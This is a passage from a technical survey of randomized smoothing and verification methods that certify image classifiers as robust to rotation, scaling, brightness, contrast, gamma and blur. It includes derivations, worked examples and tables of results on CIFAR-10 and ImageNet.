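To find L for rotation, consider a pixel at distance r from the centre. It takes its value from a point in the original picture, and that point moves by r pixel widths per radian of rotation. Pixels near the edge can therefore change fastest, but only if the picture has some contrast there. The program finds all the original pixels that the moving point passes between as the angle crosses one gap. Let m_Δ be the largest difference among any four neighbouring pixels on this path, and m the largest pixel value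 on it. The constant for rotation is the largest value, over all gaps, of

Σ 2r · m_Δ · m,

where the sum runs over all pixels and colour channels. A strict derivation of the rate of change gives a factor of 2√2 instead of 2. However, it also needs only half of h in the formula above, so the published bound is still valid.

No Lipschitz constant can bound a sudden jump in a pixel's value, such as when a corner of the picture leaves the frame and a pixel turns black. TSS-DR therefore blackens everything outside the largest centred circle, which removes about a fifth of a square picture. Because the base classifier never receives the corners, the certificate also holds however the attacker's software fills them. Inside the circle, the certificate still assumes bilinear interpolation.

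When an image is scaled by a factor s, the source point moves by r/s² pixel widths per unit of s, so values change fastest when the image is smallest. The constant therefore becomes the largest value of Σ (√2 r/a²) · m_Δ · m, where a is the smallest factor in the range. For scaling by up to 30% either way, a is 0.7 and 1/a² is about 2.

The other change handles the jumps that occur as a picture shrinks. A black border moves in from the edges, and each pixel it reaches turns black abruptly. For a picture W pixels wide and H pixels high, this happens at no more than W + H scaling factors, which the program can list in advance. It uses a grid fine enough that no gap between grid points contains more than one of these factors, then bounds the parts of the gap before and after the jump separately.

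### A worked example

Take rotations from −10° to 10°, with 556 copies and 2,000 inner angles per gap. The copies are 0.036° apart and the inner angles 0.000018° apart, which is 3.15 × 10⁻⁷ radians. Suppose that L is 5,000 for some image, and that the largest averaged squared distance in the formula is 0.0009. The squared error bound is then

0.0009 + 5,000 × 3.15 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 0.0025,

and the error bound is its square root, 0.05.

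If the pixel noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 and p_B = 1 − p_A, a copy's certified radius is 0.05 × Φ⁻¹(p_A), which exceeds 0.05 when p_A is above 0.841. If the weakest of the 556 copies has a p_A of 0.90, R is 0.064 and the program certifies the whole range. If a single copy has a p_A of 0.80, R falls to 0.042 and the certificate fails, regardless of the other 555 copies.

Using 200 inner angles per gap instead of 2,000 leaves the rotated copies unchanged but makes the steps between inner angles ten times as wide. The Lipschitz term grows to about 0.016 and the error bound to about 0.13, so every copy now needs a p_A above 0.995.

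These invented values closely match what Li and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. The table gives their average error bounds, the time to compute a bound, and certified accuracy at three noise levels. The attacker in this test could also change the brightness by up to 10%, which slightly increases the required radius.

| Copies | Inner angles per gap | Average error bound | Time for the bound | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.09 | σ = 0.12 |
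|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 | 2,000 | 0.050 | 22.5 s | 70.2% | 65.2% | 61.2% |
| 556 | 200 | 0.131 | 2.0 s | 42.0% | 59.2% | 60.4% |
| 56 | 2,000 | 0.322 | 1.9 s | 1.2% | 12.6% | 29.2% |
| 56 | 200 | 0.499 | 0.3 s | 0.0% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

More noise helps when the error bound is loose, because it enlarges the certified radius, but with the finest grid it only makes the images harder to classify. Using more computing time for a finer grid therefore improves accuracy, because the classifier can work with less noise.

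### Stopping early

Testing 10,000 noisy versions of each of 556 copies would take more than five million runs of the network for one small image. Li and colleagues avoid most of these runs with progressive sampling. The program only has to establish that each copy's radius exceeds the error bound, so it draws noisy versions in batches, recomputes the confidence bound after each batch, and moves to the next copy as soon as the radius is large enough. If a copy still falls short after about 10,000 versions, the program stops without certifying the image, because every copy must pass.

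The program divides the permitted failure chance of 0.1% among the N copies, so each copy has to meet a stricter standard. In the worked example, if all the noisy versions receive the same label, 77 are enough to show that p_A is above 0.841, but about 2,700 are needed to show that it is above 0.995. When the researchers reduced the inner angles from 2,000 to 200, the average certification time on CIFAR-10 at the lowest noise level rose from 62 to 490 seconds, probably because the looser bound made each copy's test much harder to pass, but many images came close enough to use up a large number of samples.

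### How much TSS-DR certifies

Li and colleagues reported in 2021 that TSS-DR certifies 70.6% of 500 CIFAR-10 test images for rotations of up to 10°, and 63.6% for rotations of up to 30°. On ImageNet, it certifies 30.4% for rotations of up to 30°. For scaling up or down by up to 30%, certified accuracy is 58.8% on CIFAR-10 and 26.4% on ImageNet. MNIST is much easier, with 97.4% for rotations of up to 50° and 97.2% for scaling by up to 30%. They trained the base classifiers on noisy images that had been rotated or scaled, but did not tune the training, so a better base classifier might raise these figures without any change to the proof.

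The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy shows how much robustness the certificates might be missing. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier was still correct on 69.2% of images under attacks using rotations of up to 30°, less than six points above its certified accuracy. For scaling on ImageNet, the gap is ten points, with 36.4% under attack and 26.4% certified. An undefended network kept 49.8% accuracy under the same scaling attacks, so the guarantee here means giving up 13.4 points of accuracy against attacks of this strength.

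The choice of noise level matters more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. For rotations of up to 30° on ImageNet, certified accuracy was 9.8% with σ = 0.25, 30.4% with σ = 0.5 and 20.0% with σ = 1.0. At σ = 0.25, the vote is rarely lopsided enough to give the radius that the error bound requires. At σ = 1.0, the noise hides so much of the image that benign accuracy drops to 32.2%. Certified accuracy for scaling follows the same pattern, at 7.2%, 26.4% and 17.4% for the same three noise levels.

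On CIFAR-10, by contrast, noise of 0.05 was enough, and raising it to 0.12 reduced certified accuracy for 30° rotations only from 63.6% to 59.0%. ImageNet pictures have 49 times as many pixel values, and the same rotation moves their outermost pixels seven times as far across the grid. Neighbouring rotated copies therefore tend to be much farther apart, so the classifier needs more noise to cover the distance.

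Certified accuracy declines gradually when the attacker's range grows beyond the one used in training. Li and colleagues certified the CIFAR-10 classifier they had trained for rotations of up to 30° against wider ranges. Its certified accuracy was 57.6% for rotations of up to 40°, 48.2% for up to 50° and 37.4% for up to 60°.

Certification is slow. On a machine with one Tesla T4 graphics processor, certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 53 seconds for rotations of up to 10° and 141 seconds for rotations of up to 30°. One ImageNet image took about 39 minutes for rotation and 20 minutes for scaling, so certifying 500 of them one after another for rotation would take nearly two weeks. Classifying an image without certifying it takes much less computation, because the system needs only noisy copies of the image and no rotated ones.

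TSS-DR gives a distributional certificate, because both the rotated copies and the error bound come from the clean image x. Running the same procedure on a received picture x′ would only prove that further rotations of x′ leave the answer unchanged, and the unknown original is usually not among them. TSS-DR improves on DistSPT by computing a rigorous error bound for each test image, so its ImageNet certificates cover every angle in the range, not only random ones.

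### Verifiers that trace bounds through the network

Another family of methods certifies an ordinary network, without noise or voting. These verifiers are deterministic, so their proofs can't fail because of sampling. The simplest bounds the pixel values with the same interval analysis as DistSPT, then carries those bounds through the network layer by layer. If the final bounds guarantee that the correct class always scores highest, the range is safe. However, intervals don't capture how pixels vary together. When an edge moves, one pixel brightens while its neighbour darkens, but the intervals also allow both to be bright at once. The verifier therefore has to prove the network safe on many images that no rotation can produce.

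DeepG keeps some of these connections by bounding each pixel from above and below with linear functions of the parameters. It finds these functions by sampling parameters and solving an optimisation problem, then uses Lipschitz bounds to ensure that they also hold between the samples. Semantify-NN instead writes the transformation as extra layers in front of the network. The enlarged network takes the angle as its input, so verifiers built for small numerical changes can analyse it.

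VeriVis checks every possible transformation, which works only if there are finitely many, as with shifts by whole pixels. A 32-by-32-pixel image has 1,257 such shifts of up to 20 pixels. Li and colleagues ran this enumeration on networks they trained themselves and certified 65.0% of CIFAR-10 images. A classifier smoothed over random shifts reached 80.8%. Enumeration is exact, so the difference must come from the classifiers, presumably because a vote over many shifted copies changes less when the image shifts than a single prediction does.

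For rotation and scaling, Li and colleagues list the following certified accuracies.

| Test | TSS-DR | DeepG | Intervals | Semantify-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation | 97.4% (±50°) | 85.8% (±30°) | 6.0% (±30°) | at most 92.5% (±50°) |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 70.6% | 62.5% | 20.2% | – |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±30° | 63.6% | 10.6% | 0.0% | at most 49.4% |
| MNIST, scaling ±30% | 97.2% | 85.0% | 16.4% | – |
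| CIFAR-10, scaling ±30% | 58.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |

The figures for Semantify-NN are upper bounds, because its published results give only the average certified angle, which is 46.24° on MNIST. With that average, at most 46.24/50, or 92.5%, of the images can have a certified angle of 50° or more, and the true share could be much lower.

The other columns compare whole systems, not only methods of proof. On CIFAR-10, TSS-DR certified a 110-layer network trained on rotated and noisy images, while the DeepG figures come from the trained networks supplied with its code. Li and colleagues gave DeepG about 1,000 seconds per image, several times what TSS-DR needed. The 53-point gap on CIFAR-10 at 30° is probably too large to come from differences in training alone. On ImageNet, which DeepG cannot handle, TSS-DR certified a 50-layer network.

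Deterministic verifiers have improved since that comparison. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) explain in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* that earlier verifiers were too slow to use during training, so nobody had trained networks specifically to obtain these certificates. Their verifier runs on graphics processors and is between 60 and 42,600 times faster than its predecessors. They used it to train networks that achieved the best deterministic certificates of the time, and to verify a network for autonomous driving. The table above therefore understates what deterministic methods can do, though these results do not show that they have overtaken smoothing.

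Later work has focused on tighter and faster bounds. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaces DeepG's single linear bound with several joined pieces, which can follow a pixel's changing value more closely. In April 2026, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues presented Super-DeepG in *Certified geometric robustness*. This version runs on graphics processors and covers rotation, scaling, shearing and shifts. They report that it is more precise and more efficient than earlier verifiers.

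Networks not specifically trained for rotation can be hard to certify, even over narrow ranges. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) tested networks from a verification competition on camera rolls of 0 to 5°, which rotate the image by the same angle. The verifier proved 61% of cases robust on MNIST and 69% on CIFAR-10, but none on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. Across all the camera movements tested on GTSRB, the verifier ran out of time on 178 cases, so a missing proof there does not always mean an attack exists.

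## What happens when parameters do not add, or several transformations are combined?

Smoothing over random angles or brightness shifts works because the attacker's parameter and the classifier's random one add. For other common changes, the two parameters multiply. Raising contrast by a factor of 1.5 and then by 1.2 multiplies every pixel value by 1.8. Gamma correction, which photo software uses to lighten or darken the middle tones, raises each pixel value x between 0 and 1 to a power γ. A second correction with power β gives (x^γ)^β = x^(γβ). Enlarging a picture by 2 and then by 3 enlarges it by 6, apart from resampling errors.

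Logarithms turn these products into sums, because ln(γβ) = ln γ + ln β. The classifier draws the logarithm of a random factor from a normal distribution, so the Gaussian radius applies to ln γ. With σ = 0.3, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.38, and the certificate covers every factor γ from e^(−0.38) ≈ 0.68 to e^(0.38) ≈ 1.47.

### Smoothing directly over factors

A normal distribution for the logarithm treats halving and doubling alike. Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, tried a lopsided alternative, the Rayleigh distribution, which produces only positive numbers. They set its scale so that half of the random factors lie below 1. The probability that a factor lies below z is then

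F(z) = 1 − 2^(−z²).

An attacker who applies γ above 1 stretches all the random factors by γ. The worst base classifier that fits the vote answers A only for the smallest factors, up to the point where F reaches p_A. It loses its majority when the median of the stretched factors passes that point, and since the median was 1, the stretched median is γ itself. The same argument with the largest factors gives the lower limit. If p_B = 1 − p_A, the certificate therefore covers every γ between

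√(−log₂ p_A) and √(−log₂(1 − p_A)).

For p_A = 0.9 the range is 0.39 to 1.82, and for p_A = 0.99 it is 0.12 to 2.58. The first range allows division by up to 2.6 but multiplication by only up to 1.8. Fixing the median at 1 also fixes the spread, so one cannot trade accuracy for range by changing the noise level, as one can with a normal distribution.

On CIFAR-10, Rayleigh smoothing gave higher certified accuracy for small gamma factors than normal, Laplace or uniform noise on the logarithm, but it was not the best everywhere. Muravev and Petiushko also tried the reciprocal of a Rayleigh variable, which favours large factors, but its certificates for large factors were worse than the Rayleigh ones for the matching small factors. They attribute this to gamma correction itself. Large powers make different pictures more alike and so harder to tell apart. For example, a mid-grey of 0.5 becomes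 0.933 at γ = 0.1 and 0.001 at γ = 10.

With exact arithmetic, they certified 81% of CIFAR-10 images for powers from 0.154 to 2.44, and 63% of ImageNet images for powers from 0.1 to 2.68. The ImageNet range is the widest that 1,000 random copies can certify, so the classifier must have labeled all 1,000 copies of each of those images correctly. On CIFAR-10, smoothing provided a proof but little extra robustness in practice, since an unsmoothed network trained on gamma-corrected images was about as robust.

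### Eight-bit files and rescaled pictures

Assuming exact arithmetic is optimistic, because an attacker normally supplies an image file with 256 levels per colour. Small rounding errors in dark areas can then grow considerably. Suppose the attacker's correction turns a dark pixel into 0.0015, which the file stores as 0. If the classifier then applies a power of 0.5, it gets 0 instead of 0.039.

Muravev and Petiushko handled this error with the nested construction of Fischer and colleagues, in which an inner classifier smoothed with pixel noise tolerates errors up to a bound E. On CIFAR-10 they estimated E as 0.18 for powers from 0.86 to 1.15, and 0.22 for powers from 0.71 to 1.33. These errors are smaller than those for rotation, but certified accuracy was still only 18 to 33% for the narrower range and 13 to 20% for the wider one, compared with 81% for a much wider range under exact arithmetic.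 The higher figure in each pair comes from a run that accepted a failure chance of 1% instead of 0.1%. For the narrower range, that run also used twice as many random gamma corrections.

The sample sizes explain part of the drop. Each picture received only 20 or 40 random gamma corrections, and each corrected copy had 50 noisy versions. The bound E also held for only 90% of random cases, so the researchers had to subtract at least 0.11 from p_A. With 40 copies and a failure chance of 0.1%, even a unanimous vote proves only that p_A is at least 0.84, which leaves 0.73 after the subtraction. Certifying the range from 0.71 to 1.33 requires about 0.71, so one copy classified differently was enough to lose the certificate. More computing time and a stricter E would probably recover some of the accuracy. The certificate is also only distributional.

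The same repair failed for scaling. Muravev and Petiushko studied images that are resized by a factor and then returned to their original size, which blurs them. In theory the factors multiply, but the average interpolation error on CIFAR-10 was too large for the inner classifier to handle with useful accuracy. Higher resolution had solved this problem for rotation, but it did not for scaling. Shrinking is harder than enlarging because it discards detail, while enlarging is in theory reversible. TSS-DR could certify a version of scaling that fills the border with black because it never composes two scalings.

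### Contrast and brightness together

Li and colleagues write a joint change of contrast and brightness as φ(x, (k, b)) = e^k(x + b), which adds b to every pixel value and multiplies the result by e^k. If the attacker applies (k, b) and the classifier then applies (k′, b′), the result is

e^(k′)(e^k(x + b) + b′) = e^(k+k′)(x + b + e^(−k)b′).

The contrast parameters add, but the classifier's brightness shift is multiplied by e^(−k). The transformation is therefore not additive, but it is resolvable, meaning that applying it twice is equivalent to applying it once with a parameter that does not depend on the image.

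Suppose the classifier draws k′ with standard deviation σ and b′ with standard deviation τ. The attack moves the centre of this distribution to (k, b) and changes its standard deviation in the brightness direction from τ to e^(−k)τ. Working out the worst base classifier for both changes at once leads to expressions with no workable formula, so *TSS* handles the changes one after the other.

Their Lemma 2 deals with the width. If class A has probability at least p under the original cloud, its probability under the cloud of changed width is at least

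2Φ(e^k Φ⁻¹((1 + p)/2)) − 1 for k ≤ 0, and

2(1 − Φ(e^k Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2))) for k > 0.

The worst base classifier makes all its mistakes near the middle of the cloud when higher contrast narrows it, and at the extremes when lower contrast widens it.

Lemma 3 deals with the move. Let p̃_A be the corrected probability from Lemma 2, and p̃_B the matching upper bound for every other class. The smoothed classifier keeps its answer if

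√((k/σ)² + (b/(e^(−k)τ))²) < ½(Φ⁻¹(p̃_A) − Φ⁻¹(p̃_B)).

Take σ = τ = 0.4, p_A = 0.99, k = 0.182 and b = 0.1, which raises contrast by a factor of 1.2. The certificate then follows in three steps:

1. Lemma 2 needs Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.495) = Φ⁻¹(0.505), which is 0.0125. Multiplying by 1.2 gives 0.0150, and 2(1 − Φ(0.0150)) is 0.988.
2. The left side of Lemma 3 is √((0.182/0.4)² + (0.1 × 1.2/0.4)²) = √(0.207 + 0.090), or 0.545.
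3. With p̃_B = 1 − p̃_A, the right side is Φ⁻¹(0.988), or 2.26. This exceeds 0.545, so the change is certified.

To certify a whole rectangle of parameters, from −k₀ to k₀ and from −b₀ to b₀, it is enough that a slightly stricter version of the condition holds at the corners (k₀, b₀) and (−k₀, b₀). In the example, the condition is harder to meet at the corner with lower contrast, where the corrected probability falls to 0.968 and the limit to 1.86. The left side is 0.52, which is still below the limit. The certificate therefore covers all contrast factors from 0.83 to 1.2 combined with all brightness shifts from −0.1 to 0.1.

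Wide ranges require an almost unanimous vote. With noise levels of 0.4, certifying brightness shifts of up to 0.4 requires a p_A of 0.84, and adding contrast factors down to 0.6 raises the requirement to about 0.999. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues still certified 61.4% of images for contrast and brightness changes of up to 40% each, compared with 70.0% for brightness alone and 63.6% for contrast alone. Most images that can be certified for the contrast change can evidently be certified for both. The experiments use the form (1 + c)x + b, which applies the shift after the multiplication, so a 40% shift there is a different attack from b = 0.4 in the lemmas.

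### General Lipschitz

Lemmas 2 and 3 apply only to this transformation and closely related ones. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov et al., 2023) replaces such derivations by hand with a numerical procedure for any resolvable transformation with a known formula.

Let h(β) be the probability that the smoothed classifier assigns to the correct class after the attacker applies parameter β. The procedure limits how quickly this probability can change as β moves away from the value that leaves the image unaltered. The limit has the form p(h)·g(β), where p depends only on the current probability and g only on the parameter. Dividing by p(h) and adding up the changes along a path gives two functions, ξ(h) = ∫ dh/p(h) and ĝ(β), the total of g along the path. The prediction is safe along the whole path if

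ĝ(β) < ξ(½) − ξ(1 − h),

where h is the probability on the original image. The right side measures how far the other classes have to climb from their joint probability of 1 − h to reach one half. For an additive transformation with normal noise, ξ(h) is σΦ⁻¹(h), and the condition reduces to the familiar radius σΦ⁻¹(h).

For harder transformations, a program estimates the limit by constructing the worst base classifier. It draws many random parameters and computes, for each resulting picture, how strongly its likelihood would rise if β moved slightly further. It then ranks the pictures by this increase. The worst classifier gives the answer only on the top share h, because no other classifier with the same h can change faster. The program repeats this on a grid of parameters and interpolates between the points.

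The program builds ξ and ĝ once for each transformation and noise distribution, which took 3 seconds for gamma correction and about 3 minutes for contrast with brightness. Certifying a new image then requires only the usual vote. However, both functions are estimates. Korzh and colleagues show that they barely change with more samples or grid points, which is reassuring but gives a weaker guarantee than a closed formula would. Their stated 0.1% chance of failure covers the vote but not any error in ξ and ĝ.

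The comparison with *TSS* on 500 ImageNet images needs careful reading. The figures are certified accuracies listed by Korzh and colleagues, computed with 1,000 random copies of each image.

| Transformation and range | General Lipschitz | *TSS* |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±0.4 | 69% | 68% |
| Blur parameter 1 to 4 | 59% | 59% |
| Shift ±56 pixels along each axis | 49% | 28% |
| Contrast factor 0.6 to 1.4, brightness ±0.4 | 62% | 59% |
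| Brightness ±0.2, shift ±56 pixels along each axis | 46% | 2% |

The largest gaps are for brightness and shifts, whose parameters add. *TSS* already uses the Gaussian radius for these transformations, and General Lipschitz reduces to the same formula, so a better proof can hardly explain a 44-point difference. Different networks or settings are more likely causes. In their own experiments, Li and colleagues certified 50.0% of ImageNet images for shifts of up to 100 pixels, compared with the 28% listed here for a smaller range.

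Combining contrast with brightness is a fairer test because the two proofs differ there. General Lipschitz gained three points on ImageNet and two on CIFAR-10 (85.5% against 83.4%). For gamma correction on ImageNet, it certified 66% both for powers from 1 to 2 and for powers from 0.5 to 1, while Muravev and Petiushko's method certified 54% and 61%, respectively.

The method performed poorly when contrast changes and shifts were combined. For contrast factors from 0.8 to 1.2 and shifts of up to 25 pixels along each axis, certified accuracy was 9%. Adding brightness changes of up to 0.2 reduced it to 6%, even with shifts limited to 15 pixels. Korzh and colleagues explain that so much randomness often pushed the correct class below half of the votes, which rules out any certificate.

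### When the order matters

An attacker who combines transformations can also choose their order. Shifting a picture by 10 pixels and then rotating it by 30° gives a different result from rotating it first, because the rotation also turns the direction of the shift. If R is the rotation and t is the shift, shifting first moves a point u to R(u + t) = Ru + Rt, while rotating first moves it to Ru + t. These two positions are about 5 pixels apart.

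Whether a certificate for one order also covers the other depends on the allowed range. If the attacker may shift by up to 10 pixels in any direction, both orders produce the same set of pictures, apart from resampling and lost edges, because rotating a shift doesn't change its length. If the limit is 10 pixels along each axis, the two orders can produce different pictures. A diagonal shift of 14 pixels is allowed, but after a 45° rotation it points along one axis and exceeds the limit. Li and colleagues report no certificates for rotation combined with shifts, although Engstrom and colleagues had used this combination to attack networks.

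Blur, shifts and brightness-contrast changes give the same result in any order. A blur replaces each pixel value with a weighted average of its neighbours, so adding 0.1 to every pixel before the blur has the same effect as adding it afterwards. A shift can also come before or after the blur because it moves all the neighbours together, provided that the program fills the empty border by reflection. Li and colleagues can therefore group the attacker's and the classifier's changes by type and merge each pair. Shifts add, contrast parameters add, and two Gaussian blurs act like one whose squared width is the sum of their squared widths. Only brightness needs the earlier factor e^(−k).

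Because squared blur widths cannot be negative, the classifier draws them from an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ. To certify a squared blur width a together with contrast k, brightness b and a shift of length T, the corrected probability p̃_A has to satisfy

1 − p̃_A < e^(−λa)(1 − Φ(D)), with D² = (k/σ_k)² + (b/(e^(−k)σ_b))² + (T/σ_T)²,

where the σ values are the noise levels for contrast, brightness and shift. The permitted share of wrong votes shrinks with every added transformation. At the noise levels and ranges used on ImageNet, about 99.5% of the random copies must receive the correct label.

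The ImageNet results for combined transformations are below. Squared blur width is in pixels squared, and "under attack" means empirical robust accuracy under the strongest attack the researchers tried.

| Combination and range | Certified | Smoothed, under attack | Undefended, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast ±40%, brightness ±40% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Squared blur width up to 10, shift up to 10 pixels, brightness and contrast ±20% | 32.8% | 47.4% | 4.0% |
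| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20% | 26.8% | 36.8% | 21.2% |
| The same, with a pixel change of norm up to 0.05 | 26.6% | 36.4% | 14.0% |
| Scaling ±30%, brightness ±30% | 23.4% | 36.0% | 8.8% |
| The same, with a pixel change of norm up to 0.05 | 22.6% | 35.6% | 4.8% |

Li and colleagues certified the four-part combination over much narrower ranges than its parts. When they treated the transformations separately, they certified blur up to a squared width of 36, shifts up to 100 pixels and brightness changes up to 40%, each for at least half of the images. Certified accuracy for the combination was also lower, at 32.8%. General Lipschitz certified 20% for the same four transformations over still smaller ranges (shifts of up to 3 pixels along each axis, brightness ±0.1, contrast ±5%), but used only a hundredth as many random copies per image.

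The case for certification is stronger when transformations are combined. Under attack by rotation alone, the undefended network's accuracy is 37.0%, above the certified accuracy of 30.4%. When the attacker can also change brightness, the undefended network's accuracy drops to 21.2%, below the certified 26.8%. For scaling combined with brightness changes, the undefended network's accuracy is only 8.8%.

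### Adding brightness and small pixel changes to a rotation

The pixel noise in TSS-DR can absorb the small gaps between rotated copies, but not a brightness change. On ImageNet, a shift of 0.2 has a norm of 78, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Li and colleagues therefore give the classifier a random brightness shift as well, with standard deviation σ_b. If R is the smallest certified radius among the rotated copies and M_S the rotation error bound, the answer is safe for all brightness shifts up to b₀ when

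R > √(M_S² + (σb₀/σ_b)²).

The two terms combine as the square root of the sum of their squares because the pixel noise and the brightness noise are independent. With σ = 0.5, σ_b = 0.2 and b₀ = 0.2, the brightness term is 0.5. If M_S were 0.8, R would have to exceed 0.94, and the required p_A would rise from 0.945 to 0.970.

A further pixel change of norm up to r, such as slight sensor noise or an imprecise rotation, may point in the same direction as the rotation error. It therefore adds to M_S directly:

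R > √((M_S + r)² + (σb₀/σ_b)²).

On ImageNet, allowing an extra change of r = 0.05 reduced certified accuracy only from 26.8% to 26.6%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 55.2% for rotations of up to 30° and brightness changes of up to 20%. The extra change is as large as one standard deviation of the pixel noise used by the CIFAR-10 classifier (0.05), but only a tenth of a standard deviation of the noise used on ImageNet.

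Adding brightness or small pixel changes to rotation takes relatively little extra computation because neither requires more rotated copies. Certification took about 41 minutes per ImageNet image with brightness, barely longer than for rotation alone, and 58 minutes with the pixel change. Adding scaling would take far more computation because the grid would have to cover every pair of angle and scale. If rotation and scaling each needed 556 copies separately, they would need about 309,000 together. Li and colleagues give this as a reason for testing mostly one or two transformations at a time, and add that heavier combinations produce pictures that people struggle to recognise.

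### Clipping

The algebra for brightness and contrast assumes that pixel values are unbounded, but image files store only values between 0 and 1. Brightening a pixel of 0.8 by 0.3 gives 1.1, which is clipped to 1.0. Darkening it by 0.3 then gives 0.7, although the two shifts should cancel. The same two shifts return a pixel of 0.5 to 0.5. No single brightness shift can produce both results, so with clipping the transformation is neither additive nor resolvable.

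Li and colleagues leave out the clipping of pixel values to the range 0 to 1, as do most of the methods they compare with. Semantify-NN, which verifies a transformation by writing it as extra network layers, includes it. Strictly, the brightness and contrast certificates of *TSS* cover an attacker who can pass out-of-range values directly to the classifier. Apart from rounding, they also cover ordinary image files if the attack pushes no pixel below 0 or above 1, because the classifier can leave its own random shifts unclipped. Attacks on photographs with deep shadows or bright skies often break this condition, and any darkening of a handwritten digit on a black background breaks it.

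Nested pixel noise is unlikely to compensate for the error from clipping. If an attack clips 1% of the values in an ImageNet picture by 0.2 each, the error has a norm of about 7.8, well above the 2 that Fischer and colleagues considered manageable. Gamma correction avoids clipping because any positive power of a number between 0 and 1 stays in that range, so Muravev and Petiushko had to handle only rounding error.

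The grid of TSS-DR could in principle handle clipping, because it never composes two brightness changes. Clipping never increases the distance between two images, so about 310 copies of the image at evenly spaced brightness shifts would keep every shift of up to 0.4 within a distance of 0.5 from some copy. However, the classifier would have to work under heavy pixel noise, which reduces accuracy on ImageNet far more than random brightness shifts do. Li and colleagues report no such test.

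## Can smoothing certify transformations that have no usable formula?

Some common distortions are easy to compute, but applying one twice does not produce another distortion of the same kind. Defocus blur replaces each pixel with the plain average of the pixels in a small disc around it. Along a single row, averaging three neighbouring pixels with equal weights twice gives five pixels the weights 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. These weights are unequal, so two defocus blurs do not combine into a single defocus blur. Rotational blur averages copies of a picture turned through a range of angles, and zoom blur averages copies at several magnifications. Repeating either gives extra weight to the copies in the middle of the range.

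Pixelation divides a picture into blocks and gives each block its average colour. Suppose the pixels in a row have the values a, b, c, d and so on. Pixelating in blocks of three turns the first block into (a + b + c)/3. If we pixelate in blocks of two first and then in blocks of three, the same block becomes (a + b)/3 + (c + d)/6, which depends on d, a pixel outside the block.

These transformations are therefore not resolvable, and the proofs for brightness, contrast and Gaussian blur do not apply to them. TSS-DR's grid never composes two transformations, so it could in principle cover them, but someone would have to derive by hand how fast the pixels can change under each one. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a neural network to imitate the transformation and analyses that network.

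### A network that imitates the blur

The imitation is called a surrogate network, and it has the form

τ(θ, x) = H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)),

where θ is the transformation parameter, such as the strength of the blur. F₂ turns the image x into an array of hidden values, F₁ turns θ into an array of the same size, and H turns their sum into the altered picture. Hao and colleagues use a U-Net, a standard network for turning one image into another, as H. For F₁ they found that a linear function, A₁θ + b₁, was accurate enough.

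The smoothed classifier draws a random θ with standard deviation σ₁. It also adds Gaussian noise θ′, with standard deviation σ₂, to every hidden value. The base classifier then receives the picture H(F₁(θ) + θ′ + F₂(x)). This second source of randomness is what makes a proof possible:

1. The attacker applies the surrogate with parameter ξ, and the classifier receives the result, y. Its hidden array is F₂(y).
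2. If the attacker raises ξ by a small amount t, the hidden array changes by about Jt, where J is the derivative of F₂(y) with respect to ξ.
3. Raising the classifier's own random θ by t would change the array by A₁t. For an additive transformation the two changes could be equal. For defocus blur they differ by (J − A₁)t.
4. Shifting the hidden noise θ′ by (J − A₁)t makes up this difference. The attacker's step therefore has the same effect as shifting both kinds of noise, and the Gaussian argument applies to the pair.

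Measured in standard deviations, the combined shift for each unit of ξ is at most

M* = max √(1/σ₁² + ‖J − A₁‖²/σ₂²),

where the maximum runs over all parameters the attacker may choose. The certified radius is

R = (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / (2M*).

If J equals A₁ everywhere, M* is 1/σ₁ and the formula reduces to the familiar radius for additive transformations.

With σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.2, p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and no mismatch between J and A₁, the radius is 0.64. A mismatch of 0.4 reduces it to 0.45, and a mismatch of 1.2 reduces it to 0.20. Doubling σ₂ would raise the last radius to 0.36 if p_A stayed the same, but stronger hidden noise also distorts the image more, which tends to lower p_A. When Hao and colleagues tried sixteen combinations of the two noise levels for rotational blur on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy ranged from 16.1% to 48.4%.

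M* depends on the image, because y comes from x, but not on the base classifier. The certificate is therefore distributional, like that of TSS-DR. Hao and colleagues also find M* by a numerical search over the parameters, and if the search misses the true maximum, the radius will be too large. TSS-DR rules this out for rotation by bounding what happens between the points of its grid.

### Does the certificate cover the real blur?

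The theorem concerns an attacker who uses the surrogate, but a real attacker uses a lens or an image editor. Hao and colleagues therefore assume that the surrogate's image never differs from the true one by more than ε in ℓ2 norm. They state that the radius for the true transformation is then at least R(1 − Aε), where A depends on how sharply F₁ and F₂ respond to their inputs. They conclude that the error can be ignored in practice and say that their results include the correction, but they give no values for ε or A.

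This leaves the guarantee for real blur incomplete. The researchers train the surrogate to have a small average error on randomly altered images, but the theorem requires an error bound that holds at every parameter in the range. The proof of the correction also appears to have a gap. It assumes the second derivative of the smoothed classifier is at most a fixed multiple of the first, which is false at a peak, where the first derivative is zero and the second usually is not. A corrected version probably exists, but its constant would have to depend on the noise levels too.

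A rough calculation suggests that the surrogate's error could matter. Suppose that the surrogate is wrong by 0.01 per pixel value on average. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the distance between the two pictures is at least 0.55. If F₂ passes on this distance unchanged, the hidden array moves by 0.55, which is about 2.8 standard deviations when σ₂ is 0.2. By the Gaussian theorem, p_A would have to exceed 0.997 to cover this error alone, without any margin for the blur itself. F₂ may well shrink such differences, but only a measurement could show this. Apart from the numerical search for M*, GSmooth establishes robustness to the surrogate, but robustness to the real transformation depends on an error limit that nobody can check from the published figures.

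### How much GSmooth certifies

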